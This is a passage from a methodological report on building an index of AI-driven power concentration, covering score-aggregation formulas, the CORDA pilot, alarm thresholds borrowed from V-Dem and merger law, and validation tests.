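### When one failure is enough

Suppose that all five components of the three-country example are necessary to keep power dispersed. Then the failure of any one check is sufficient for power to become concentrated.

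The formula has to reflect this. If *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the dispersal scores and a product is the right rule for dispersal, then:

concentration = 1 − (*d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ × *d*₄ × *d*₅)

Country B has one low score, 0.1 for human cooperation. Multiplying its scores gives 0.066, so its concentration score is 0.93. Averaging them gives a concentration score of only 0.26, close to country A's 0.20.

The subtraction has to come last, after the dispersal scores are multiplied. Because democracy indices often multiply their components, a researcher might convert each dispersal score into a concentration score first and multiply the results. B would then get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00009, the lowest score of the three countries. That formula treats every failure as necessary for concentration, so B's good courts and elections would count as near-proof that its leaders couldn't seize power.

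INFORM, an index of countries' risk of humanitarian crises, has the same problem. Its scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017), in *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*, reason that a country is at high risk if it is badly exposed to either natural hazards or armed conflict. They therefore reverse both scores, rescale them to run from 1 to 10 so that a single zero can't make the whole mean zero, take the geometric mean, and reverse the result.

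For a country that scores 9 for natural hazards and 1 for conflict, the average is 5 and the ordinary geometric mean is 3. INFORM's reversed geometric mean gives about 6.5. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) approves of the reversal because it gives more weight to the higher risk, as INFORM's developers intended.

### Why sound countries look dangerous

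The reversed product can seriously overstate concentration when a country falls a little short on every component. Country A scores 0.8 on all five components, and none of them has failed, but its concentration score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. Few people would conclude from A's record that power there is two-thirds of the way to being fully concentrated.

A dispersal score of 0.8 for elections means that the elections are good but have some flaws, and minor flaws in five checks don't amount to the collapse of one. Dispersal scores aren't probabilities. If 0.8 were the probability that each check would hold in a crisis, and the checks failed independently, 0.67 would be the probability that at least one of the five failed.

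Adding components makes this worse. If researchers split checks on the executive into courts and the legislature, and A scored 0.8 on both, its concentration score would rise from 0.67 to 0.74. Anyone who wanted to make power look more concentrated could do so by adding components.

Using the geometric mean instead of the product brings A back to 0.20. But it also lowers B to 0.42, and adding components can now make a score too low instead of too high. If B had five more components, all at 0.9, its score would fall to 0.28, even though its leaders could still govern without anyone's help.

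Another option is to use the highest concentration score among the components, which is the same as subtracting the lowest dispersal score from 1. The results for all three countries are:

| Formula for concentration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1 − geometric mean of dispersal scores | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 − product of dispersal scores | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
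| Highest concentration score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only the last formula ranks B as the most worrying country. It has the same weaknesses as the minimum, such as ignoring every component but the worst.

### A takeover needs all its parts

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a three-part definition that requires acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment all to happen, whereas everything so far has assumed that one failure is enough. Under this definition, the correct rule is to multiply the concentration scores directly.

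Suppose coders apply the definition to country B. They give it 0.9 for acquisition, because its leaders can run the state with machines. They give it 0.3 for disempowerment, because most citizens still have their rights and incomes, and 0.1 for entrenchment, because the leaders still obey parliament, which could order them to rehire the soldiers. The product is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027

As an answer to whether extreme concentration has already happened in B, 0.027 is reasonable. As a warning, it is useless. A made-up history of the country shows why:

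| Year | Acquisition | Disempowerment | Entrenchment | Product | Highest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

The product rises by 0.022 between the first and second years, when B's leaders gain the ability to rule alone. It rises by 0.477 between the third and fourth years, when people can do little about the concentration of power. A product responds weakly to a change in one part while the others are low, and entrenchment will usually be the last part to rise. Taking the cube root would raise the second year's score from 0.027 to 0.30, which is easier to read but still far below 0.9.

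INFORM uses a rule of this kind for its overall risk score, which is the product of the cube roots of its scores for hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. The risk is zero if any of these scores is zero, since a cyclone that hits an uninhabited area harms nobody. INFORM treats one severe hazard as enough for a high hazard score, but treats hazard, vulnerability and weak coping capacity as all necessary for a crisis. These rules are consistent because the first measures hazard and the second measures the risk of a crisis.

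It is easy to overlook that the effect of a geometric mean depends on whether high scores are good or bad. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek say that a geometric mean of INFORM's three dimensions favours countries with balanced scores. That is true when high scores are good, but a high INFORM score means high risk. A country that scores 5 on all three dimensions gets 5, while one that scores 9, 5 and 1 gets about 3.6, so the unbalanced country looks safer.

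### A warning measure and an outcome measure

Country B can therefore score 0.90 or 0.93 on one measure and 0.027 on another, and both scores can be right. Its leaders no longer face one of the checks that would stop a takeover, but they haven't carried out a takeover. Any single formula would misrepresent one of these facts, so the index needs two measures with different rules.

The warning measure should show whether any check has failed, so a high score on one component should be enough to raise it. A legislature needs this measure when deciding whether to buy 10,000 police drones. The outcome measure should show how far someone has acquired power, used it against most people and made it permanent, and it should be high only when all three have happened. Researchers need it to find out whether a law prevented extreme concentration of power.

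Other projects already separate the two in some form. INFORM publishes Risk, Warning and Severity as distinct products, each with its own documentation. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes a monthly record that runs alongside the annual indices. The record covers events that signal a significant change in a country's democracy and "events to watch", which signal that such a change is very likely soon.

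The World Bank's Compound Risk Monitor, which tracks threats such as famine, conflict and disease, comes closest to the warning measure described here. According to its *Methodology*, it flags a dimension when one indicator passes a high-risk threshold, even if all the others look fine. It also scores countries' underlying vulnerability separately from emerging threats. According to its *Dimensions*, the emerging conflict score is the highest of several indicators. One of them rises to 10 out of 10 after a single attempted coup, so a fall in protests that month can't cancel it out.

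This kind of rule will produce false alarms, especially when one of the indicators is poor, which is a reason to name the component behind each warning so that readers can check it. Readers can dispute "B: 0.90, because leaders could govern without soldiers or officials" much more easily than "B: 0.90" alone.

### Publishing a profile with no total

The index could avoid choosing a formula by publishing only the component scores, much as Kim and colleagues and International IDEA avoid a single total. Skaaning and Hudson prefer to let users see each aspect separately, and they think countries can achieve democracy in many different ways. They also hold that popular control and political equality are each necessary for democracy and jointly sufficient, which could be an argument for multiplying the scores.

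A profile can settle some comparisons without a formula. Country A scores higher than country C on every component, so power is more dispersed in A under any sensible rule. B scores higher than A on four components and lower on one, so the profile leaves that comparison open. Leaving it open is honest, but many comparisons would end this way. If five component scores were unrelated, one of two countries would beat the other on all five only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Real components tend to rise and fall together, so the true share would be higher, but an AI index has to detect the kind of unevenness B shows.

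The bigger problem is that readers will combine the scores themselves. A reader who glances at B's row of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 will probably conclude that B is mostly fine, which amounts to averaging. Kim and colleagues argue for an index partly because the Human Development Index and the HHI became influential by reducing complicated subjects to single numbers. The Compound Risk Monitor shows how hard it is to avoid combining scores. Its *Methodology* says that like-for-like rankings of countries are inappropriate, but then recommends a combined score to decision-makers who want to compare countries like-for-like.

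It is probably best to publish the profile as the main result, with the warning measure and the outcome measure next to it, and never to combine the two measures. Averaging B's 0.90 and 0.027 would give 0.46, which describes neither its danger nor its present condition.

### The CORDA pilot index

At least one group has built an index on a closely related subject and published what happened when it changed the formula. CORDA, whose members describe themselves as students who care about democracy (*CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*), released a pilot in 2026 that scores 27 countries on their current vulnerability to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Higher scores mean less vulnerability.

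The pilot has five "drivers":

| Driver | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|
| Economic inequality | AI replaces workers, and governments come to depend less on taxing incomes |
| Information environment | Synthetic content and targeted propaganda spread |
| Elite defection | Winner-take-all gains break up the usual balance among elites |
| State capacity | AI develops faster than governments can regulate it |
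| Polarisation | Social media algorithms amplify outrage |

CORDA's researchers followed the OECD's guidelines and collected 117 indicators, 29 on AI and 88 on the general health of democracy. They rescaled the indicators to make them comparable and counted each one only for countries with data on it, so countries are not penalized for missing data.

Scores range from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the top ten countries are all liberal democracies. Authoritarian countries score low on every driver. Hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, do fairly well on information, elites and polarisation but badly on inequality and state capacity.

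These results are less informative than they look, because three-quarters of the indicators measure democracy in general. The index would have put democracies at the top even if AI made no difference. The researchers included these 88 general indicators so that authoritarian countries would score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. They did this because a colleague's unpublished case studies suggested that less capable AI is enough to endanger people where power is already concentrated.

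The ranking hardly changed when the researchers tried other weights, rescaling methods and ways of filling gaps in the data, but it did change when they replaced the arithmetic mean of the drivers with the geometric mean. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th out of 27 because of its relatively weak score for polarisation.

The CORDA pilot uses the arithmetic mean mainly because it is simple. The mean assumes that strong drivers can make up for weak ones. CORDA's team acknowledges this, accepts that a rule rewarding balance would also be defensible, and remains undecided. Simplicity is an advantage in a pilot, but it is not evidence that a calm political culture can make up for a weak state. It is an especially awkward reason here because CORDA is meant to detect risks before they materialise, and averages give poor warning when strong drivers hide a weak one.

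Switching to the geometric mean wouldn't necessarily improve the index, though. Polarisation is the lowest-scoring driver for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking, so among those countries the geometric mean mostly penalises polarisation. Polarisation's indicators also agree least with one another, and the researchers suspect that it differs in kind from the other four drivers. New Zealand's fall of nine places therefore depends heavily on the weakest measurement in the index. Low polarisation is also hardly necessary for dispersed power, since one group may find it very hard to control people in a bitterly divided country.

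The researchers list many other limits. They don't consider the five drivers comprehensive, and they want to add ways that AI could strengthen existing authoritarian methods, such as surveillance and loyalty screening. They treat AI as a tool, not an actor with its own objectives. They don't count its benefits, such as better fact-checking, or unintended harms, such as gradual disempowerment. They also plan to cover more countries, check their handling of missing data and regroup indicators to match the statistical results.

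The most important omission is the use of AI inside the executive branch, where it could remove the check provided by officials who might refuse an order. CORDA's researchers recognise this and say it is hard to turn into indicators. Until the index includes such indicators, country B could get an excellent score under either mean, and no other formula would fix this, because no driver covers the country's one failure.

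### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

Once New Zealand's government knows that one formula puts it 10th and another puts it 19th, it has a favourite formula. The builders of an index may have favourites too, even if they don't notice. They should therefore choose the rule before they have any real scores. Kim and colleagues would have experts agree in advance on the audience, the form of the results and how to check whether different dimensions of power are comparable. The rule for combining scores needs the same treatment, in roughly this order:

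1. Write down whether the measure is a warning or an outcome, and who will use it for what.
2. Imagine each component at zero while all the others are perfect. If one group could then get its way over everyone else, a failure of that component has to be able to raise the warning by itself. If not, average the component with others that can make up for it.
3. Invent several countries, including some uneven ones, and ask experts to rank them by how worrying they are before showing them any formula.
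4. Calculate every candidate formula for the invented countries, and reject those that contradict the experts' ranking without a good explanation.
5. Publish the chosen rule, the reasons for it and at least one rejected alternative before coders submit their first ratings.

The second step will cause the most argument. Human cooperation passes the test fairly clearly, because leaders who need nobody's cooperation can ignore a court ruling or an election. It is less clear whether access to advanced AI passes, because a company with sole access to the best models might still have to obey a government with a loyal army, unless the models were good enough to defeat that army. Experts who disagree about this should say so in the published reasons.

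For the fourth step, suppose the experts rank B as most worrying, then C, then A, and add some other requirements for a warning measure. The candidates would do as follows:

| Requirement | Average | 1 − geometric mean | 1 − product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ranks as more worrying than C | No | No | No | Yes |
| A gets a low score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting a component into two equal halves changes nothing | No | No | No | Yes |
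| A second failure raises the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The highest score meets three of the four requirements, and publishing the second-highest score next to it would largely meet the fourth. B's two scores would be 0.90 and 0.10. If the dispersal score for its elections then fell to 0.1, the highest score would stay at 0.90 and the second-highest would rise to 0.90.

Statistical checks can wait until there are real data, but they shouldn't overrule the reasons for the choice. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek describe statistical soundness as necessary but not sufficient for a sound index. Human cooperation, for example, might turn out to have little correlation with the other four components. In a warning measure, that would be a reason to keep it, even if a statistician suggested dropping it or giving it less weight, because the other components couldn't reveal its failure.

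If the builders find a mistake in the rule after the first scores appear, they should publish the old and new results together and recalculate earlier years. Otherwise, a country could seem to become safer only because the formula changed. INFORM recalculates at least the previous five years whenever its method changes.

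## Setting thresholds and alarms

Country B's warning score is 0.90 out of 1, but its legislature still needs a cut-off to decide whether that is high enough to act on. People also use cut-offs to sort cases into types and to decide whether a change is real, and a cut-off that suits one of these purposes can be badly wrong for another.

### Sorting countries into types

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into four types. Its rules combine cut-offs on indices with cut-offs on single questions, which experts answer on a scale from 0 to 4.

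| Type | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | Nothing: it fails the tests below |
| Electoral autocracy | Above 1 for multiparty elections, for both the chief executive and the legislature |
| Electoral democracy | Above 2 for multiparty elections and for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on the electoral index |
| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus above 3 for transparent law enforcement and for access to justice (men and women separately), and above 0.8 on the liberal component |

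The single questions are needed because an index lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A country could score above 0.5 on the electoral index without holding a fair election, but the separate test for fair elections stops it from counting as a democracy. An AI index could, for example, count a country as "dispersed" if its five components average above 0.6 and none is below 0.3. Country A passes, C fails on the average, and B fails because it scores 0.1 for human cooperation, even though its average is 0.74.

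Lührmann and colleagues admit that their cut-offs are arbitrary. Other researchers' cut-offs are arbitrary too. Lührmann and colleagues cite the political scientist Matthijs Bogaards, who found at least 14 ways of using Freedom House's ratings to separate democracies from autocracies, and at least 18 ways of using Polity's. Their own first attempt classed Hungary and Tunisia in 2016 as liberal democracies, along with the United States before the civil rights improvements of 1968. They added the questions about law enforcement and justice to fix this. The fix was sensible, but they could make it only because they already knew roughly where Hungary belonged. Nobody has a list of known cases of extreme AI-driven power concentration to use for correcting a first attempt.

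V-Dem's best idea for setting thresholds is to mark a grey zone around each cut-off. It publishes a range around each score that has a 68% chance of containing the true value. If the range crosses a cut-off, the country gets a plus or minus sign to show that it might belong in the next type up or down. North Macedonia scored 0.53 on the electoral index in 2016, just above the cut-off of 0.5, but its range went down to 0.48. If the errors follow a bell curve, there was about a 27% chance that its true score was below 0.5.

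Grey zones can greatly affect headline findings. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but 13 of the democracies might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies. There could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies, and autocracies may not be in the majority.

### The new label for the United States

The same report moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy after more than 50 years in the higher category. The formula for V-Dem's liberal democracy index implies that the country's liberal component fell from about 0.89 in 2024 to about 0.74 in 2025, below the 0.8 cut-off. This suggests that V-Dem's experts now see much weaker limits on the executive.

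The United States still passes every test for an electoral democracy, and experts last rated its elections in 2024, so the label does not show that American elections got worse. The label also has a plus sign, which means the country may still be a liberal democracy.

A change of label also doesn't show how much a country's democracy has declined. The United States dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 on the liberal democracy index during Trump's first term but kept its label. Canada now has the same label and plus sign as the United States, but it isn't among the 44 countries where Nord and colleagues find democracy in decline.

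Counting people by their country's label can also exaggerate change. The share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in a single year, almost entirely because one large country fell below the threshold. An AI index that reported "the share of humanity living under concentrated power" would jump similarly whenever China, India or the United States changed type. The index should report the average score next to any such figure.

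### Deciding that a change is real

Scores fluctuate from year to year, so a project needs a rule for which changes to ignore. V-Dem's report counts a single indicator as declining only if its score has fallen by at least 0.5 points, usually on a scale from 0 to 4, and the margins of uncertainty around the old and new scores do not overlap. For an index that runs from 0 to 1, the fall must be at least 0.05. The minimum fall screens out changes too small to matter, and the overlap test screens out changes that could easily be noise.

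Suppose experts' rating of whether ministers obey the courts falls from 3.0 to 2.4. If both ratings have a margin of 0.2, the ranges are 2.8–3.2 and 2.2–2.6. They don't overlap, so the decline counts. If the margin is 0.4, the ranges are 2.6–3.4 and 2.0–2.8, which overlap, so the decline doesn't count.

The second test is stricter when the ranges are wider. With 68% ranges of equal size and independent errors, chance alone would produce an apparent decline with no overlap about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for 95% ranges. An AI index that tested five components in 200 countries would make 1,000 comparisons a year, so it could produce up to 80 false declines with 68% ranges and about three with 95% ranges. Requiring a minimum fall would remove some of these. The index's publisher should say which ranges it used.

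Comparing two dates can miss a slow decline or put it in the wrong decade. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, instead look for whole periods of change in V-Dem's electoral index. An episode of decline begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode is over once the score stops changing for five years, rises by at least 0.03 in one year, or rises by at least 0.10 over five years. Its end date is the last year before that in which the score fell by at least 0.01.

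An invented country shows how this works:

| Year | Score | Total fall | What an observer knows that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.02 | There has been a small fall, perhaps noise |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 | The same |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | The same |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.08 | The country is close to the cut-off |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.11 | An episode of decline began in year 1 |
| 6–9 | 0.59 | 0.11 | The episode may or may not be over |
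| 10 | 0.59 | 0.11 | The episode ended in year 5 |

The method works well for dating past declines. Maerz and colleagues date Turkey's decline from 2007, while a yes-or-no measure would show no change until democracy broke down in 2014. But as an alarm, the method can be very late. V-Dem's 2026 report added Croatia and Cambodia to its list of declining countries, measuring Croatia's decline from 2012 and Cambodia's from 2015. Cambodia's score had been falling by tiny amounts for a decade.

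The end of an episode can be identified only in hindsight, as in year 10 of the example. The 2026 report removed Bangladesh and Tanzania from the list because their declines had ended in 2021, although both countries' scores fell again in 2025. An episode can also end because the country has become a stable autocracy, which is why Russia and Türkiye left the list in earlier years.

This delay can create a false impression of improvement. The number of declining countries fell from a peak of 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but Nord and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the drop. Slow declines already under way will join the 2025 count only once they pass 0.10, and the 2021 count has risen since V-Dem first published it.

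V-Dem partly makes up for the delay by listing countries close to the cut-off. Of the ten countries that joined the main list in 2026, four had been on the previous year's watchlist and two more had been recorded as near misses. The United States was not among these six. A watchlist can give early warning of a slow decline, but it is little help when a country goes from well clear of the cut-off to past it in a single year.

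Waiting for a confirmed episode before acting is also risky, because it often means acting too late. Of 84 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 65 (77%) ended in the breakdown of democracy. That share probably overstates the danger to a country whose episode has just been confirmed, because a coup can lower the score by 0.10 and end democracy in the same year.

The cut-offs are at least easy to challenge. Maerz and colleagues chose them by checking the results against known cases, and the documentation for *get_eps*, the software function that finds the episodes, lists each default so that users can change it. An AI index should also publish its rules as working code.

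### When most alarms are false

An alarm has to pick out a few dangerous cases from many safe ones, so even an alarm that most people would consider good can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose, for illustration, that an index covers 200 countries and companies, of which 1% are in danger. Its alarm catches 80% of the dangerous cases and wrongly goes off for 5% of the safe ones. On average, it would flag about ten safe cases and fewer than two dangerous ones.

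There are two dangerous cases, so the alarm catches an average of 1.6. There are 198 safe cases, so it produces 9.9 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 9.9) ≈ 14%

About six out of seven alarms are false, so an alarm is not proof of danger. It is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of danger from 1% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%.

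| Version of the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| Catches every dangerous case | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| Goes off for only 1% of safe cases | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Needs a second, independent test to agree | 1.3 | 0.5 | 72% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more of the dangerous cases, which hardly helps because there are so few of them. The second test in the last row is as accurate as the first. Requiring both to agree gets rid of nearly all the false alarms, but it misses 36% of the dangerous cases instead of 20%. The tests must also make different mistakes, so the second should use another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the systems.

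Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the alarm leads to. It makes sense to act if:

chance that the alarm is right × harm that acting would prevent > cost of acting

If there is a 14% chance that a country is really in danger, a response is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about seven times its cost. A $5 million audit of a police force's AI systems would have to prevent about $36 million of damage if the danger were real, and losing control of the police would do far more damage than that.

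Acting on weak evidence is most justified when the harm is hard to reverse. A government can delay a drone contract because of a false alarm and sign it six months later, but a legislature that ignores a true alarm may lose the army's willingness to enforce its laws and be unable to restore it by a vote.

But a response can be hard to reverse too. If a president takes over a leading AI laboratory because of a false alarm about its chief executive, the alarm has helped to concentrate power. An alarm that is right 14% of the time can justify an audit, a pause or a public hearing, but emergency powers need much stronger evidence.

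The risk of a false alarm also grows over time. If a safe country had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and each year's errors were independent, it would have a 40% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Governments would soon learn to ignore the index unless its publishers said in advance that most first alarms would be false and kept the first response modest.

### Fourteen months late

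V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, so if a president had begun ignoring the courts in January 2025, the scores would not have shown it for 14 months.

That delay is tolerable for studying constitutions, but AI changes much faster. In November 2026, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In 14 months, it would grow by a factor of:

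2^(14 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 15

An annual index could therefore describe a country's safeguards as they were when the best AI systems could complete tasks only a fifteenth as long as they can now.

The trend seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put the growth over 14 months between 12-fold and 20-fold. The task lengths are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, that could bias the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

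AI's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into power. A model that can do a month of a civil servant's work changes nothing in a ministry until the ministry installs it, and building enough robots to replace an army would take years. So the components need different review schedules. Access to advanced AI can change with one release and needs checking at least every quarter. The need for human cooperation probably changes more slowly, but coders should review it whenever a government buys a major new system. They can score courts and elections annually, as long as someone watches for sudden events in between.

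### Faster trackers

International IDEA's monthly Democracy Tracker, which covers 173 countries, is designed for such events. Analysts search news from more than 120,000 outlets, along with court judgments, laws and reports from other organisations, and publish by the middle of the following month. An event on 1 January should therefore appear within about six weeks.

Analysts first ask whether an event bears on an aspect of democracy that the annual indices cover, and then whether it has changed the situation enough that the country's annual score will very likely change. They rate events that pass both tests on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive. Events "to watch" get a neutral rating and are included only if a significant effect is very likely within 12 months. Analysts left out the Maldives' ban on tobacco for anyone born since 2007 because they saw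 too little evidence that it affected basic welfare. They included a Pakistani law creating a commission for minority rights because it changed the country's institutions.

The tracker reports quickly, but International IDEA warns that its ratings aren't comparable between countries or over time, so they can't be added up into a score. The tracker also leaves out events that merely continue an existing situation. Analysts do look for patterns that have lasted at least three months, but a monthly filter could still miss a decline like Cambodia's, which consisted of many small steps, if no single step was large enough to report. The cumulative rule that Maerz and colleagues use is better suited to gradual declines, so an AI index needs both a monthly filter and a cumulative rule.

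The Human Rights Foundation's Tyranny Tracker classifies countries instead of scoring them. *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding* (El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio, 2026) explains that researchers collect evidence on 45 indicators, and the foundation's regional policy heads then classify each of 179 countries as democratic, hybrid authoritarian or fully authoritarian. They review the classifications every year "or whenever merited", so they can reconsider a country before the next annual review if, for example, a president gains control of a court.

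Their central test is whether the outcome is uncertain when someone challenges executive abuse in court. If everyone knows the government will win every important case, the courts no longer constrain it. By this test, they class Singapore as hybrid authoritarian, although the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy. They find that Mexico's courts can still check the executive, while Nord and colleagues have classed the country as an electoral autocracy, with a plus sign, since 2024.

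The same test would work well for AI. Before a regulator's case against a leading AI company reached court, coders could ask several lawyers to estimate the regulator's chance of winning. If they all put it near zero in case after case, even when the law favored the regulator, the regulator probably couldn't enforce the law against that company.

The Tyranny Tracker's weakness is that it depends so much on a few people's judgement. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, and the classes determine which governments it campaigns against. Its staff may well be right about Singapore, but an outsider can't recalculate the answer as they could with a numerical rule. Qualitative judgement is more useful for identifying cases that need urgent attention than for deciding what a law requires a government to do.

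### Learning from merger control

Competition law has a long record of attaching consequences to a number. The United States' 2023 Merger Guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares. They treat a merger as presumptively illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. When companies with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by:

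(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

In a market that is already highly concentrated, a merger between companies with shares of 10% and 6% would raise the index by 120 and trigger the presumption. If the shares were 10% and 4%, the increase would be 80, too small to trigger it.

The rule requires both a high level and a significant change, so a tiny deal in a concentrated market doesn't trigger it. Companies planning large mergers also have to notify the government and wait before completing them, which gives officials a chance to act while the change is still easy to prevent. Crossing the threshold shifts the burden to the companies but lets them present evidence that the merger would do no harm, which is sensible when an alarm is often wrong.

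The cut-offs are still policy choices. The 1982 US merger guidelines classified a market as highly concentrated if it scored above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 2010 guidelines raised the threshold to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800. A market that stayed at 2,000 would have left the top category in 2010 and re-entered it in 2023.

Merger rules also have a large gap, because they apply only when companies merge. NVIDIA could go from 20% of a market to 83% by selling better chips and never trigger the presumption. Most of the dangerous changes described so far don't involve a merger either. An AI rule would need other triggers, such as a government buying systems that could replace soldiers, a company withdrawing its best model from outside users, or a minister gaining sole control over a police system's instructions. Whoever made the change would have to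 give notice and show that someone could still stop them.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

The publisher of an index can't force anyone to act, so a legislature would have to write the duties into law. It should do this before anyone knows which government or company will cross the line first. Each threshold needs a trigger, a person who has to act, a deadline and a way to end the alarm. For human cooperation, the rules might be:

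| Stage | Trigger | Duty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One panel finds that leaders could govern for a month if half the army and civil service refused to work | An independent auditor inspects the systems within 30 days | The auditor disagrees with the panel |
| Warning | The auditor agrees | The government pauses further purchases and has 60 days to answer the findings in parliament | Two reviews in a row find that leaders could not govern for even a week |
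| Emergency | A warning is in force, and leaders defy a court or an election result | Parliament votes within a week on measures that it listed in advance | Parliament votes to end it |

The triggers are written in words because people can argue more sensibly about whether leaders could govern for a month than about whether a score is 0.6 or 0.7. Most of the duties apply at the warning stage. By the emergency stage, a vote in parliament may have no effect, so foreign suppliers of chips and AI services could promise in advance to suspend deliveries if that stage is reached.

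It should be harder to end an alarm than to start one. Sierra Leone and Sudan have stayed close to the cut-offs for episodes of decline for several years, and both dropped off V-Dem's main list in 2026 while remaining on its watchlist. If the same threshold started and ended an alarm, small changes in the ratings would switch it on and off. Requiring two good reviews against a stricter standard before ending an alarm prevents this. It also accounts for the delay before anyone can be sure a decline has ended.

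Before adopting a threshold, its designers should test it on their existing data and publish the number of alarms it would have produced each year. If 60 of 200 cases would have set off an alarm, nobody would have the staff to investigate them. The designers should also announce how they will treat cases whose margin of uncertainty spans the threshold. It makes sense to include these cases if the response is cheap, such as an audit, but to require the whole margin to be past the threshold if the response is expensive.

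## Testing the index when evidence is hidden or manipulated

Before a legislature bases legal duties on a score, someone has to check whether the score measures the concentration of power. McMann, Pemstein and colleagues (2016) set out a sequence of checks in *Strategies of Validation* and ran them on V-Dem's corruption data. They treat validity as a matter of degree, so they look for strengths and weaknesses instead of setting a pass mark. Corruption is a useful precedent for AI-driven power concentration because the people who know most about it often have reasons to hide it.

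### What V-Dem's tests found

The sequence starts with coverage, which is whether the questions capture the whole concept and nothing else. V-Dem defines corruption as the use of public office for private gain, and its six questions cover ministers, civil servants, legislators and judges. They leave out bribes to journalists, because journalists may not hold public office, and vote buying, because it may keep a politician in office without enriching him. Other measures have worse coverage. For example, researchers have used one international crime survey as a general measure of corruption, though it asks only about bribery.

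The answers to the six questions also rise and fall together, which McMann and colleagues take as evidence that the questions measure one thing. This is weaker evidence that they cover everything they should, since answers to six questions about the same ministers would also rise and fall together. A more useful test for an AI index would be to ask outsiders to invent ways of concentrating power that none of its questions would detect.

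The next test is to compare the scores with what other people have found. A research assistant used published sources to write accounts of corruption in four countries without seeing V-Dem's scores. The sources on Georgia describe a dramatic fall in corruption after the 2003 revolution, when the new president fired all the traffic police. V-Dem's scores drop steeply then, while two rival indices show a mostly gradual decline. Zambia fits less well, because V-Dem shows an improvement in the late 1990s that the published accounts don't mention. This is a good test, but it isn't fully independent, because V-Dem's experts may have read the same sources as the assistant.

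V-Dem's researchers also compared their electoral index with other democracy measures. The correlations ranged from 0.85 with Polity to 0.94 with the Unified Democracy Scores, which combine nearly every earlier measure. A perfect correlation with Polity would have been a bad sign, because Polity rated South Africa as highly democratic before 1994, when most of its people could not vote.

The third test is whether coders' traits predict their ratings. V-Dem found few links for the electoral index, apart from the effects of birthplace and ideas of democracy described earlier. Supporters of free markets, for example, did not give significantly better ratings to countries with free markets. On a few questions about corruption, women rated countries as more corrupt than men did. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but if a panel gained more women, its ratings could show a rise in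 corruption that hadn't happened. People building an AI index should run the same test on coders' former employers, shareholdings and forecasts of AI progress. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years may find a government contract more alarming than a sceptic does.

The last test is whether scores predict later events, and V-Dem has less evidence for this. Its watchlist gave warning of some recent declines, but V-Dem draws up both the watchlist and the list of declining countries from the same index, so this mostly shows that the index predicts its own later scores. A harder test would use events that other people record, such as coups or leaders who refuse to leave office. The index should also outperform a forecast based only on last year's score and national income, because income predicts the survival of democracies fairly well even though it doesn't measure democracy.

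### Why agreement can prove little

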